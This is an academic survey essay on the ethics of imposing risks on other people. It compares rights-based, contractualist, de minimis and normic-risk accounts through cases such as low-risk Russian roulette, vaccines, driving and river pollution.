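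Smith replies with a case in which the player has no wish to endanger anyone. The man's toaster is broken, and a third party will give him toast if he plays low-risk roulette on his neighbour. He wants only the toast, just as he did when he used his toaster. Yet his act is hardly better than playing for the thrill, and a bystander could still use force to stop him. In Smith's reverse case, a man who doesn't want toast runs his toaster solely to expose his neighbour to a tiny risk of fire. His motive is nasty, but if the neighbour broke his fingers to stop him, our sympathies would quickly switch to the man with the toaster.

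A defender of McCarthy could say that the man in the first case does intend the risk, as a means to getting his toast. Smith is not sure this is right. He argues that if the man intends the risk here, he must also intend it when he uses his toaster, since in both cases he adopts a means he knows is risky.

Whether that explanation works depends on what the third party wants. If he wants the neighbour to be in danger, the man needs the risk to get his toast, whereas he doesn't need his toaster to be dangerous. But suppose the third party only wants to see someone pull a trigger and would accept an unloaded gun, and the man can't tell whether his is loaded. The danger then does nothing to help him get his toast, but it is still wrong for him to aim at the neighbour and fire. Intention may make some risky acts worse, but it does not fully explain why low-risk roulette is wrong.

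### Paying for risks

McCarthy links rights closely to compensation, which creates another problem. If everyone who infringes a right owes compensation, drivers seem to owe something to every pedestrian they pass, even those they don't harm. McCarthy considers two ways to pay. Under the Direct Payment Rule, whoever imposes a risk pays for it immediately, so imposing a one-in-ten chance of a $100 loss costs $10. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, the person pays only if the harm occurs, and then covers the full loss.

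McCarthy argues that the promise of full payment already compensates people for bearing the risk, since they lose nothing if no harm results and the payment makes up for any harm they suffer. The Natural Lottery Rule is also much easier to follow. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, it requires one payment for every 10,000 that the other rule would require, and nobody needs to know the probability. The rule resembles what people already do. It also gives McCarthy another argument against the High-Risk Thesis, because someone who imposed only a very small risk may owe compensation if harm results, and this is hard to explain if the victim had no right against the risk.

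However, the duty to compensate may bring back the paralysis problem. McCarthy says the Natural Lottery Rule fully compensates people only if payment is guaranteed, and he accepts that in practice it is not. Some drivers could never pay for the injuries they might cause, and no driver can compensate a person she has killed. A driver who imposes a risk of death would therefore have to pay people directly for the risk itself. The woman on her way to the supermarket exposes each of a thousand people to a 1 in 15 billion chance of death. At $10 million per death, she owes each of them about a fifteenth of a cent. She cannot find and pay them all, so requiring her to do so before she drives would prohibit her from driving.

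In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend McCarthy's approach. They discuss his case of a hospital visitor whom scientists accidentally expose to radiation, giving her a small chance of an incurable cancer. If she is compensated only when she is dying, hardly any sum will be enough. But the scientists could immediately pay her what she would have accepted beforehand to run the risk. This solution works well when the person exposed is a single known visitor, but not when a thousand passers-by are exposed.

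For larger groups, Handfield and Pisciotta suggest a Hybrid Rule. Each person who imposes a risk is liable for its expected cost, but the money goes to whoever suffers harm. In their example, ten drivers each impose a 5 percent risk of a $200 injury on each of the other nine. Each driver is liable for nine contributions of $10, payable only if someone gets hurt, and an injured driver receives the full $200. The sums balance on average, because the drivers are liable for $900 in total and the 4.5 expected injuries would cost $900. This works much like insurance, so nobody has to track down pedestrians or pay for a whole injury alone, though it still cannot compensate people who are killed.

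McCarthy could say that people owe nothing for risks as small as the driver's. That would weaken his case for the Risk Thesis, because he treated the sick man's debt as evidence that the owner of the drug had a right. If the driver owes the pedestrians nothing, even in principle, the same reasoning suggests that they had no right against the risk.

### One person's prospects at a time

Contractualists weigh risks without adding up different people's burdens. On T. M. Scanlon's version of the theory, an act is permissible only if it is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and the strongest single objection decides the matter. If we can either save Ann's life or spare any number of other people a headache, we should save Ann.

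It is less clear how strong an objection to a risk is. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) discusses Rahul Kumar's example about air travel. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, lives under a flight path. He and ten million others each have a one in a million lifetime chance of being injured by falling debris, and one day Jeb loses an arm. "Ex post" contractualists consider the objection of whoever ends up injured. They seem to have to ban flying, since someone will almost certainly lose an arm or worse, and preventing that matters more than anyone's holiday. "Ex ante" contractualists consider each person's prospects beforehand. On this view, each person under the flight path has a much weaker objection, because the injury counts at only a millionth of its full weight. Kumar takes the ex ante view and would permit flying if airlines take due care and compensate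 the injured.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) sets out and criticises Johann Frick's defence of the ex ante view, which uses a case about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying, so we should expect about 1,000 deaths. Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The riskier vaccine is then worth 9.99 to each child, and anyone who cared only about one of them, Ann, would choose it for her. The same is true of every other child, so Frick concludes that we can justify this choice to all of them.

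Barbara Fried asked in a paper's title whether contractualism can save us from aggregation, the practice of adding up benefits and burdens across people. Rüger quotes her observation that no real-world act is certain beforehand to harm anyone, since even a gun aimed at someone's head might misfire. If objections weaken as harm becomes less likely, then in practice every objection depends on expected harm, and many small benefits may again outweigh a death. James describes the resulting dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). Ex post contractualism has trouble justifying the risks of most public policy, while a fully ex ante version may be hard to distinguish from cost-benefit analysis.

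Rüger tries to show that aggregation does return. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes and will kill them all unless we choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the one fragile box, the person inside dies and the others are unharmed. If he shoots at the 25 strong boxes, flying glass permanently disfigures everyone in them, lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists agree that if we can see Zeta in the fragile box, we should save her. But suppose the boxes are opaque and each hostage is equally likely to be in the fragile one. Shooting at the strong boxes gives each hostage an expected well-being of 9.52, and shooting at the fragile box gives 9.62. On the ex ante view, we should then let the person in the fragile box die.

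With these values, the ex ante view spares the person in the fragile box if there are fewer than 20 others and sacrifices that person if there are more than 20. Rüger considers this dependence on numbers just the kind of aggregation that contractualists wanted to avoid. Frick calls it "counting the numbers without aggregating". Frick has a point, since each hostage, thinking only of himself, would choose the same gamble.

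That defence does not apply when some people bear the risk and others get the benefit, as in Jeb's case. In such cases, the ex ante view may give too little weight to the number of people at risk. If a death counts as $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk gives each of the million people downstream a $10 objection. A polluter who would save $10,000 by putting the chemical in the river has the strongest single claim, so on this view he may do it, although someone will probably die. McCarthy avoids this result because he allows the rights of the million people to add up.

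Frick recognises a similar problem. In one of his cases, a mining company can either rescue Jones, who is trapped underground, or spend the money on cutting 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. He would rescue Jones, whose individual claim is strongest, although the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average. Frick's theory still favours rescuing Jones, which he concedes goes too far. He would add a separate principle that takes account of the total loss of life.

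Endörfer raises a further problem about what we owe Jeb after the accident. We could promise $500,000 to anyone the debris injures, or pay each person under the flight path 50 cents now and nothing later. For risk-neutral people, the two offers are equally good beforehand, and a dollar now would be better than the promise. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb that he has already been paid. McCarthy has much the same problem, since he prefers the Natural Lottery Rule to direct payment mainly because it is easier to follow. If paying everyone in advance became cheap, he would have little reason to insist that Jeb get more than 50 cents. Suikkanen tries to avoid both extremes by counting the harms that occur as well as the risks people live under.

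### Tenenbaum against multiplication

McCarthy and the ex ante contractualists all multiply harms by their probabilities. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, calls this the multiplicative model and argues that many deontologists should reject it. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. Tenenbaum's definition covers any theory on which an act's rightness depends on a probability multiplied by a value, so it also covers Barrington's filter.

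Multiplying by probability makes sense for someone trying to produce as much of something as possible, such as an investor comparing expected returns. But a deontologist who forbids lying because it is disrespectful is not trying to minimise total disrespect in the world. It is not clear that an act with a 50 percent chance of being a lie is half as disrespectful as a lie, or what that would mean.

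Tenenbaum agrees that probability matters. If driving a truck across farmland is wrong because children might be playing there, the presence of more children can't make it permissible. If the truck is carrying food to a famine, the driver may have to cross the fields during the harvest, when the children are almost certainly elsewhere. But these judgements show only that a higher chance of harm never helps to justify an act, not that we should multiply the harm by its probability.

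In Tenenbaum's alternative, moral rules apply to kinds of act. One rule might forbid killing, another might allow endangering someone's life only for a very significant good, and a third might allow trivial risks for small goods. Probability is only one of the things that determine which rule applies. Tenenbaum says he is such a bad shot that driving someone home might be more likely to kill them than firing at them a few times from ten metres away. Even so, only the shooting counts as endangering someone. The same distinction would give the right verdict on low-risk roulette.

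The boundary between endangering someone and imposing a trivial risk is vague, and Tenenbaum thinks it should be. Suppose it is wrong to shoot at an attacker because the bullet would probably hit a bystander. Aiming a millimetre further away makes hitting the bystander slightly less likely, but that does not seem enough to make the shot permissible. If we multiply each harm by its probability, however, some change of that size has to make it permissible.

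Tenenbaum also thinks that a series of acts can be wrong even though each act is permissible. A man takes his dog to an office where one colleague, he doesn't know which, is severely allergic. The colleague is in danger only if the two of them get stuck in a lift with the dog, so an occasional ride is fine. Then the man becomes the lift operator and rides up and down all day. Each ride is as safe as before, but he should now leave the dog at home. McCarthy's weighing has trouble explaining this if each ride with the dog does enough good to justify its own small risk, because the good and the risk then increase in proportion with the number of rides, and the total good still justifies the total risk.

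When a single act spreads danger over many people, Tenenbaum considers the danger as a whole. In one of his cases, starting a car would release a virus that is virtually certain to kill one person somewhere in the world. Each person's chance of being the victim is about 1 in 7 billion, but Tenenbaum says it would still be impermissible to drive to buy running shoes. The ex ante view has difficulty explaining why, since each person has at most a tiny objection.

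Tenenbaum's account still needs a line between trivial risks and endangering, and its two rules that allow risks for the sake of some good look like McCarthy's scale with only two steps. He says little about what places an act in one category or the other, but suspects that it depends on what would happen if people generally ignored risks of that kind. Holding a baby out of a high window for some fresh air might be fairly safe once, but a parent who habitually ignored such risks would put the baby in serious danger. This test is useful for familiar acts but harder to apply to a new activity, because people may not know how its risks add up or have a settled view about whether it counts as endangering anyone.

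## Ignoring very small probabilities

McCarthy and Tenenbaum disagree about how to treat a small chance of harm, but on both views a driver needs some reason, even a minor one, for imposing it. The de minimis principle is more lenient, since it lets her ignore any possibility whose probability is below a set value, t. The name comes from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

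A de minimis risk doesn't count against an act at all, while a risk that is too small to infringe a right can still count against it. Ignoring a risk is also different from accepting it. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, point out that a patient might accept a high risk of side effects because a medicine is likely to do enough good. The patient considers the risk and decides to take it, whereas someone who applies the de minimis principle leaves the risk out of the decision from the start.

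Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) states the rule precisely. For each act, the agent lists the possible outcomes and removes any with a probability below a threshold t. The agent then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and chooses the act with the highest expected value as usual. Suppose a trip to the shop has an 80 percent chance of success, a 16 percent chance of ending at a locked door and a 4 percent chance of a flat tyre, and that t is 5 percent, which is far higher than a realistic threshold. The agent removes the flat tyre and divides the other two probabilities by 0.96, which raises them to about 83 and 17 percent. Smith's version allows agents to ignore outcomes below the threshold but does not require them to.

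### Bernoulli's coin game

The idea comes from a gambling puzzle called the St Petersburg paradox. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed it in 1713 using a die, and his correspondent Cramer later simplified it to a coin, which is tossed until it lands heads. The player wins 1 coin if that happens on the first toss, 2 if it happens on the second, 4 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Each possible prize adds half a coin to the expected value (½ × 1, ¼ × 2, ⅛ × 4), and there are infinitely many possible prizes, so the expected value is infinite. Yet Cramer wrote that no sensible person would pay 20 coins to play.

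Bernoulli gave his explanation in a letter of 1714, translated in Bernoulli's *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). He wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Cramer preferred the explanation that money matters less the more of it one has. In 1728 Bernoulli replied that people refuse the game because they are almost sure to lose, and he tried to work out how small a probability must be for them to ignore it. He reasoned that a man who won't pay 20 coins must regard winning 32 or more as impossible. The chance of winning that much is 1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 + …, or 1/32. If the man ignores every chance up to 1/32, only the prizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 coins remain, and the game is worth 2 coins to him. In 1732 Bernoulli also counted the 16-coin prize, which has a chance of exactly 1/32, and got 2½.

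Bernoulli admitted that the limits of these small probabilities "are not precise". Cramer thought this favored his own solution, because he could ask himself how much money would still make a difference to him but could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

The naturalist Buffon proposed that people may disregard a chance of 1 in 10,000 or less, in an essay of 1777 that Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca translate in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, he reasoned from the fact that a healthy man of 56 gives no thought to dying within the next 24 hours, although mortality tables put the odds against it at only 10,189 to 1. One objection is that people may ignore risks they ought to consider.

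Bernoulli and Buffon were thinking about risks to oneself, Bernoulli about a gambler's money and Buffon about a man's own death. Their thresholds are much too high for risks to other people. Suppose a man loads one bullet into one of six six-chambered revolvers, picks a revolver at random, and fires it once at a sleeping person. The chance of killing the sleeper is 1 in 36, which is below Bernoulli's limit, so the man could leave the sleeper's death out of his decision.

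### Why people want the rule

One reason for ignoring very small probabilities is that nobody can think of everything. When Smith is missing an ingredient while cooking, he wonders whether the shop is open but not whether he will kill someone on the way there. Another philosopher, Nicholas J. J. Smith, argues that ignoring such outcomes can be rational. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument, everyone agrees that we should ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, but nobody can be required to apply that standard with infinite precision. So for any decision, there must be some small probability below which it is rational to ignore an outcome. The threshold can vary between decisions, so the argument does not justify ignoring half a million separate one-in-a-million chances. The argument also shows only that some threshold exists, and that threshold might be far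 below the driver's 1 in 15 million.

The rule also protects people from extravagant threats and promises. In Martin Smith's version of Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands his wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike that would kill billions of people. Smith doesn't believe the threat but can't rule it out. If the chance that the stranger is telling the truth is one in a billion, refusing leads to several deaths in expectation, which is worse than losing a wallet. If Smith thinks the chance is lower, the stranger can keep the expected number of deaths as high by threatening to kill more people. Someone who ignores chances below t can keep the wallet whatever the threat.

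Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. One of his cases, which Barrington describes, is a coin game with prizes in days of life. The player has 1,000 days left to live, the prizes start at 2 days and double with each toss, and the game stops after 999 tosses. The game's expected value is 999 days, but a player who gives up 999 days to play has a 7 in 8 chance of ending up with fewer than 10. In a passage quoted in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, Monton argues that because people live only once, they have good reason to avoid gambles that will probably make their lives go badly.

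This is a good argument about gambling with one's own life, but it has little bearing on risks to others. A person who turns down Monton's game would almost certainly not have won the improbable prize, but across all the ten-mile drives in the United States, the improbable outcome happens thousands of times a year.

One way to resist the mugger without ignoring small probabilities is to limit how much any outcome can matter, though deaths beyond some number would then add almost nothing. Recent work has looked for a middle way. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) calls a theory fanatical if it always prefers some tiny chance of a large enough gain to a smaller, certain gain, and holds that common sense requires a more moderate view. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes, from fairly fanatical to fairly anti-fanatical.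 Tarsney adds that many people will find it less strange to give great weight to a tiny chance of disaster than to a tiny chance of a huge gain, but a single value of t does not distinguish between the two.

Absolutists probably need the rule most, since without it, treating a death as infinitely bad would require Barrington's commuter, Gary, to stay home. With the rule, a person can hold both preferences that Smith describes: never to sacrifice an innocent life to spare any number of people a headache, but to drive to the pharmacy for one friend with a headache.

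### What gets lost below the threshold

When people leave a possibility out of a decision, they also leave out how unlikely it was and how bad it would have been. Barrington shows that this leads to bad choices.

Suppose a rule gives a clinician an absolute duty not to kill patients but lets her ignore risks below a threshold t of 1 in 500,000. Each dose of a vaccine has a 1 in 100 million chance of being defective and killing the patient. While waiting for her next patient, the clinician mixes a chemical into one dose that turns it bright pink and raises its chance of killing to 1 in 1 million. She should obviously throw the pink dose away. But both risks are below t, so under the rule it doesn't matter whether she injects the pink dose or an ordinary one.

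A defender could lower t to a value between the two risks, say 1 in 50 million. But suppose a new batch then arrives that has been kept colder, has a bluish tint and is ten times as safe as the original. To rank the blue vaccine best, the defender has to lower t again.

| Vaccine | Chance of killing the patient | t = 1 in 500,000 | t = 1 in 50 million | t = 1 in 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
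| Pink | 1 in 1 million | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Original | 1 in 100 million | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Blue | 1 in 1 billion | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

With the last threshold, the original vaccine is no better than the pink one and worse than giving no vaccine. It was the best choice a minute earlier, and nothing about it has changed since.

The rule also makes the severity of an outcome irrelevant when its probability is below t. If Gary may ignore the chance of a fatal crash, he has no more reason to avoid a car that would set off the world's nuclear weapons in a crash than an ordinary one. In Lundgren and Stefánsson's more everyday example, an analyst has to rank two playground paints by their health risks. The paints are identical, except that one could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child will use the playground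 is below t, the analyst must rank the paints as equal. The rule even implies that people may ignore a safety measure that costs nothing.

Monton and others would add a tie-breaker: if one option is at least as good in every possible situation and better in some, choose it. This gives the right answer about the paint, but it fails in a case of Barrington's. A surgeon can treat a patient's depression with either of two brain implants. Depending on her genes, which the surgeon can't test, one implant will cure her and the other will do nothing, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Whichever implant he uses also has a 0.2 percent chance of malfunctioning and paralysing her. If that happens, the second implant would still cure her depression, while the first would not. The surgeon should clearly choose the second. But if he ignores the chance of a malfunction, the implants are equally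 good, and the tie-breaker doesn't favour the second because the first is better if the patient has the genes that suit it.

The tie-breaker doesn't settle the vaccine case either, since the original dose might be the defective one. The clinician could compare the probabilities of death, but the rule requires her to ignore them. Rethink Priorities asks why she could use them to choose between two vaccines but not to decide whether to vaccinate at all.

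### Bets and insurance

Ignoring a possibility also affects every other choice that depends on it. In Barrington's example, a man has promised not to play the trumpet while his housemate Leonard is at home. Leonard sleeps at home on one random night a year, so the chance that he is in on a given night is 1 in 365. If t is 1 in 350, the man may ignore that chance and play. The man's friend Jimmy, a billionaire, then offers him a bet. Jimmy will pay him $1 billion if Leonard is at home, and the man will pay Jimmy a penny if not. The bet is worth about $2.7 million to the man on average, but if he has ruled out Leonard's being at home, he must treat it as a certain loss of a penny.

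The defender could use one threshold for playing the trumpet and another for the bet, so Barrington combines the two choices. Jimmy offers a gold trumpet, which comes with the bet, and a silver one, which doesn't. If the man ignores the chance that Leonard is in, choosing the gold trumpet means paying a penny for nothing. If he counts that chance, he also has to count the chance of breaking his promise, which he regards as infinitely bad, so he can't play the gold trumpet. Therefore, no value of t leads him to choose it.

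Insurance is a more common bet of this kind. At $10 million per death, covering a 1 in 15 million chance of causing one is worth about 67 cents a trip. A driver who treats the chance as zero would pay nothing for that cover. This is a serious fault in a rule about endangering other people, because their compensation often depends on the driver's insurance. The forum post “Most* small probabilities aren’t pascalian” observes that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or try to prevent them.

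Low-risk Russian roulette is also a problem for this rule. In Smith's version, someone can get painkillers for a friend either by driving to the pharmacy or by entering an innocent person in a lottery in which one ticket means death. With enough tickets, the chance of a death is below t either way, so the rule favours the lottery if its painkillers are slightly cheaper. Smith thinks a person has to consider the victim's death however many tickets there are, and he would set the threshold by how abnormal an outcome is, not how improbable.

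### Ten thousand towns

Rethink Priorities discusses Chappell's example of an asteroid that is about to destroy all life on Earth. A billion people could each launch a missile with a one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. If they all did, the chance of success would be about 63 percent. But if everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody will think a missile is worth its cost, and the asteroid will kill everyone.

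Lundgren and Stefánsson develop this kind of problem into a dilemma. They first argue that no single threshold could suit every situation. Martin Peterson had suggested that nobody doubts that a one-in-a-trillion lifetime risk is negligible, but if 10²⁰ people each faced that risk, 100 million of them would be expected to die. In a village of 100 people, a 1 in 10,000 risk to each would result in only 0.01 expected deaths. So t has to depend on the context, including how many people are at risk, and someone has to decide what the context is.

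Suppose a new chemical gives each of ten million people a one-in-a-million chance of death. They live in 10,000 towns of 1,000 people, so the chance that somebody dies in any one town is about 1 in 1,000. Across the country, we should expect ten deaths, and if the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is only about 1 in 22,000. A principle that lets each town ignore chances below 1 in 500 would therefore let every town ignore a chemical that will almost certainly kill someone.

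The alternative is to apply the principle to the whole population over time. A regulator would then have to estimate the chemical's effects on everyone it will ever reach, and the effects of other chemicals that people are likely to introduce later. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that no ordinary decision-maker can do this. A decision-maker who could do it would have little use for the principle, because the main appeal of ignoring small risks was not having to analyse them.

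Weighing every risk avoids this dilemma because expected deaths add up. A town that counts its hundredth of a death, or in this case its thousandth, accounts correctly for its own share without knowing anything about the other 9,999 towns. Under a threshold, thousands of small shares can each count as zero. The towns could adopt a lower threshold to account for one another's risks, but setting it correctly would require knowing how many towns and chemicals there are.

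### A habit instead of a theory

The most common defence is that the principle is a practical shortcut. On this view, a perfect reasoner would not need it, but people with limited time and knowledge make better decisions if they ignore very small risks. Sometimes the shortcut leads to the same choice as a full analysis. Lundgren and Stefánsson report that this can happen when small risks cost much more to remove than large ones. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) report that Aven and Seif defend the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice".

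Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that anyone applying the shortcut properly still has to consider all the other risks, so it saves no effort. This seems too strict, because a shortcut doesn't need perfect information and one body can do the calculations for everyone else. Road safety agencies, for example, count deaths across a whole country and can judge which precautions are worth requiring. A driver who takes those precautions can reasonably ignore the remaining 1 in 15 million risk. Regulators who treat a one-in-a-million risk as negligible might be doing something similar, provided they have counted how many people face it and how many such risks there are.

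However, this defence establishes much less than the principle was supposed to. It explains why the driver need not think about killing someone, but her drive is permissible because somebody has weighed the good that driving does against the deaths it causes. She should also drop the habit when a safer option has no disadvantages, as in the paint case.

Smith argues instead that a decision theory doesn't have to supply the threshold t. On his view, each decision-maker can set t, guided by our judgements about particular cases. In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023), Lundgren and Stefánsson object that such a principle permits people to exclude more or less whatever they already think they should exclude. Smith replies to their objections in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* and suggests modifications to the theory.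 An adjustable threshold may be enough to describe a person's preferences, but a town deciding about a chemical needs to know what its threshold should be.

Rethink Priorities would limit the rule to probabilities that people can't estimate. A fair roulette wheel has a known 1 in 38 chance of landing on 12, but the evidence isn't good enough to tell whether the chance that the mugger is honest is one in a billion or one in a trillion. When a probability is that uncertain, a person may round it down to zero. This version of the rule lets people ignore the mugger's offer but not the risks from the vaccine or the asteroid, since the clinician knows the defect rates and the people launching missiles know the odds.

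For risks to other people, though, it has an odd result. The driver could not ignore the risk in a ten-mile drive, because that risk is well measured, even though the rule was meant for cases like hers. But a factory owner releasing an untested chemical might be allowed to ignore the danger because nobody has studied it. Lundgren and Stefánsson mention the opposite policy of lowering the threshold, or not using one, when the probabilities are uncertain. That policy is better when someone else bears the risk, since otherwise people could have their risks treated as negligible by not investigating them.

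## Judging a risk by how normal the harm would be

Low-risk Russian roulette is a problem for most views that measure risk by probability, because adding revolvers can make the chance of death as small as anyone likes. Another way to distinguish roulette from driving is by normality. Nozick considered whether the activity is a normal part of life, while Smith considers whether the harm would be a normal result of the act.

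### Trains, mines and toasters

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick points out that mining and running trains can endanger a passer-by at least as much as forced Russian roulette with enough chambers. A society might still allow mining and trains but forbid the roulette, because only the first two are valuable enough. Nozick was concerned with the fear that many small risks together might cause, even if no single one would. Since banning them all would be stricter than necessary, a society could ban less valuable activities until the total danger was low enough. Nozick saw that this raised a problem for his own theory, because without a state nobody would be entitled to decide which activities to keep.

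This may explain why a society would ration risky activities, but not what is wrong with a single game of roulette. If only one man in the country plays, with a million revolvers, stopping him hardly reduces the total danger.

Nozick made his remark about normal life while discussing a different question, namely who deserves compensation when others forbid them to do something risky. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If other people forbid him to drive for their own safety, Nozick suggests that they should compensate him, because almost everyone drives and being unable to is a serious disadvantage. They would owe nothing to a man they stopped from playing Russian roulette on them. Nozick worried that this distinction depends on how one describes the act. Hardly anyone plays Russian roulette on strangers, but one could also describe it as a more dangerous way of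 having fun, and nearly everyone has fun.

Charles Fried proposed that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death because each would gain the freedom to pursue his own ends. Nozick replies that a child who dies from such a risk never gets a comparable benefit.

Smith treats Nozick's remarks as an explanation of why driving is permissible and Russian roulette is not. Smith's counterexamples are the rare toaster and Shirley Jackson's "The Lottery", in which villagers stone the loser to death. A defender of Nozick could answer that the villagers are mistaken and their lottery has no real value. But toast also has little value, and making it is still permissible.

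### Two bombs

Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, introduced normic risk, which is higher the less special explanation a harm would need if it happened. They started from two cases by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard in which an evil scientist has hidden a bomb in a populated area. In the first, the bomb will explode if six particular numbers come up in the next national lottery draw. In the second, it will explode only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen decides to speak a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates odds of 14 million to one in both cases but considers the first bomb far riskier.

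Pritchard's explanation is that the first bomb could more easily go off, since a few balls falling differently would be enough. On his "modal" account, a risk is greater the less the actual world would have to change for the bad event to happen. Ebert and colleagues object that if the event does happen, no change is needed, so the risk must have been as high as possible. If so, someone about to drill into an old wall cannot judge the risk of asbestos to be low without assuming that the wall contains none.

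They propose to look at normality instead, which depends on how much explanation an event would need, not on how often such events happen. Six numbers have to come up in the draw, and these six would need no more explanation than any others, whereas a ten-goal win by the worst team would need a lot. Smith compares a poker player whose opponent beats her three of a kind with a passenger whose 20-minute bus ride takes much longer. The player was unlucky, but nothing out of the ordinary had to happen for her to lose. Something must have delayed the bus, such as a breakdown, traffic or roadworks.

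The bomb cases are weak evidence for a new kind of risk. When Ebert and colleagues surveyed 105 people, respondents tended to prefer the second bomb, but most judged the two risks equal. The odds stipulated for the second bomb are also hard to believe. A bookmaker quoted 5,000 to 1 on a ten-goal upset like the one Pritchard describes. If all three events had about that chance and were independent, the probability of an explosion would be about 1 in 125 billion. Anyone who senses this has an ordinary probabilistic reason to prefer the second bomb. A better argument for normic risk is that it can distinguish the roulette case from the toast case.

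### Ranking the possibilities

Smith makes the idea precise with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could go. The most normal worlds have rank 0, the next most normal have rank 1, and so on. The abnormality of a harm, given an act, is the rank of the most normal world in which the act causes the harm minus the rank of the most normal world in which the act takes place. The subtraction is necessary because the act may itself be abnormal. For example, people rarely play Russian roulette on sleeping strangers, but the measure should include only the further explanation that the stranger's death would need once someone has done so.

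According to Smith's Normic High-Risk Thesis, an act infringes a person's right if harm to that person would be a normal enough result, with an abnormality below a threshold t. Low abnormality means high normic risk, so the right protects people against harms that would need little explanation.

Suppose a man makes toast and his neighbour dies in a fire. We would ask how that could have happened. The toaster or the wiring might have been faulty. There must have been something flammable nearby or a gas leak, and the man must have failed to put out the fire or raise the alarm, perhaps because he was asleep or had left the house. If he had instead played Russian roulette and the neighbour had been shot, we would have no such questions. The bullet had to be in some chamber, and the one lined up with the barrel was as normal a place for it as any other. The same would be true with 100,000 revolvers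 instead of one.

Smith doesn't assign ranks to particular acts. For illustration only, each special circumstance in the table below adds one rank, and t is set at 1.

| Act | Chance that someone dies | Special circumstances needed | Abnormality | Infringes a right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette, one revolver | 1 in 6 | None | 0 | Yes |
| Roulette, 100,000 revolvers | 1 in 600,000 | None | 0 | Yes |
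| Ten-mile drive | 1 in 15 million | One, such as brake failure | 1 | No |
| Making toast | In the order of one in billions | Electrical fault, flammable material, no alarm | 3 | No |

The thesis implies the same verdict on roulette however many revolvers are added. Its verdicts also don't depend on the player's intentions, or on letting someone's wish for toast override a neighbour's right.

Smith keeps a role for probability alongside normality. He lists three claims that all sound true: doubling the number of revolvers halves the risk of Russian roulette, roulette is always riskier than making toast, and making toast carries some risk. They cannot all be true of the same kind of risk, because enough halvings would bring the risk of roulette below that of toast. In his view, the first claim is about probability and the second is about normality. Probability then explains why playing with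 100,000 revolvers is less bad than playing with one, and normality explains why it is still very different from making toast.

A change to the roulette case shows a weakness in the thesis. Suppose the man aims a fully loaded pistol at the sleeper and pulls the trigger with the safety catch on, and the catch fails once in 600,000 pulls. The chance of death is the same as with 100,000 revolvers. But if the sleeper died, we would want to know why the catch had failed, so the abnormality on the table's scale is 1, the same as for the drive. The thesis therefore gives the sleeper no right against the act, although a bystander would surely be justified in grabbing the man's wrist. Raising t to 2 would protect the sleeper, but it would also give people a right against careful driving.

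The ranks also depend on how we describe the act. A fatal crash needs a special explanation if the act is "driving to the shops", but much less of one if it is "driving to the shops with worn-out brakes". Smith thinks the right descriptions are fairly clear in his examples, but admits that harder cases may need a more principled approach. Nozick had similar difficulty deciding whether to count roulette as a way of having fun.

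### From one person to a group

The man with the toxic chemical could put a million people at low individual risk and still probably harm someone. Smith shows that a high normic risk to a group, by contrast, always means a high normic risk to at least one member. This is because the most normal world in which someone in the group is harmed must be one in which some particular member is harmed. If harm to C has an abnormality of 4, harm to D 2 and harm to E 5, then harm to at least one of them has an abnormality of 2. If all the members are at equal risk, a high normic risk to the group means a high normic risk to every one of them.

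The result for the river case depends on details that McCarthy left out. Smith first supposes that each person's exposure would vary over some range and that the highest amounts in the range cause harm. In that case, someone who fell ill would just have been unlucky, as in roulette. Dumping the chemical in the river then infringes a million rights, and dumping it in the pond, where the neighbour's exposure varies in the same way, infringes one. This is the correct ranking, which the probabilistic version of the thesis failed to give.

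The same reasoning may forbid too much. When a woman drives to the supermarket, bystanders breathe in varying amounts of her exhaust too, and perhaps nothing special has to happen for one of them to breathe in enough to fall ill. If so, her exhaust puts everyone nearby at the highest possible normic risk, however small the probability of illness, and no choice of t above zero can change that. The paralysis problem would then return for any act that slightly pollutes the air.

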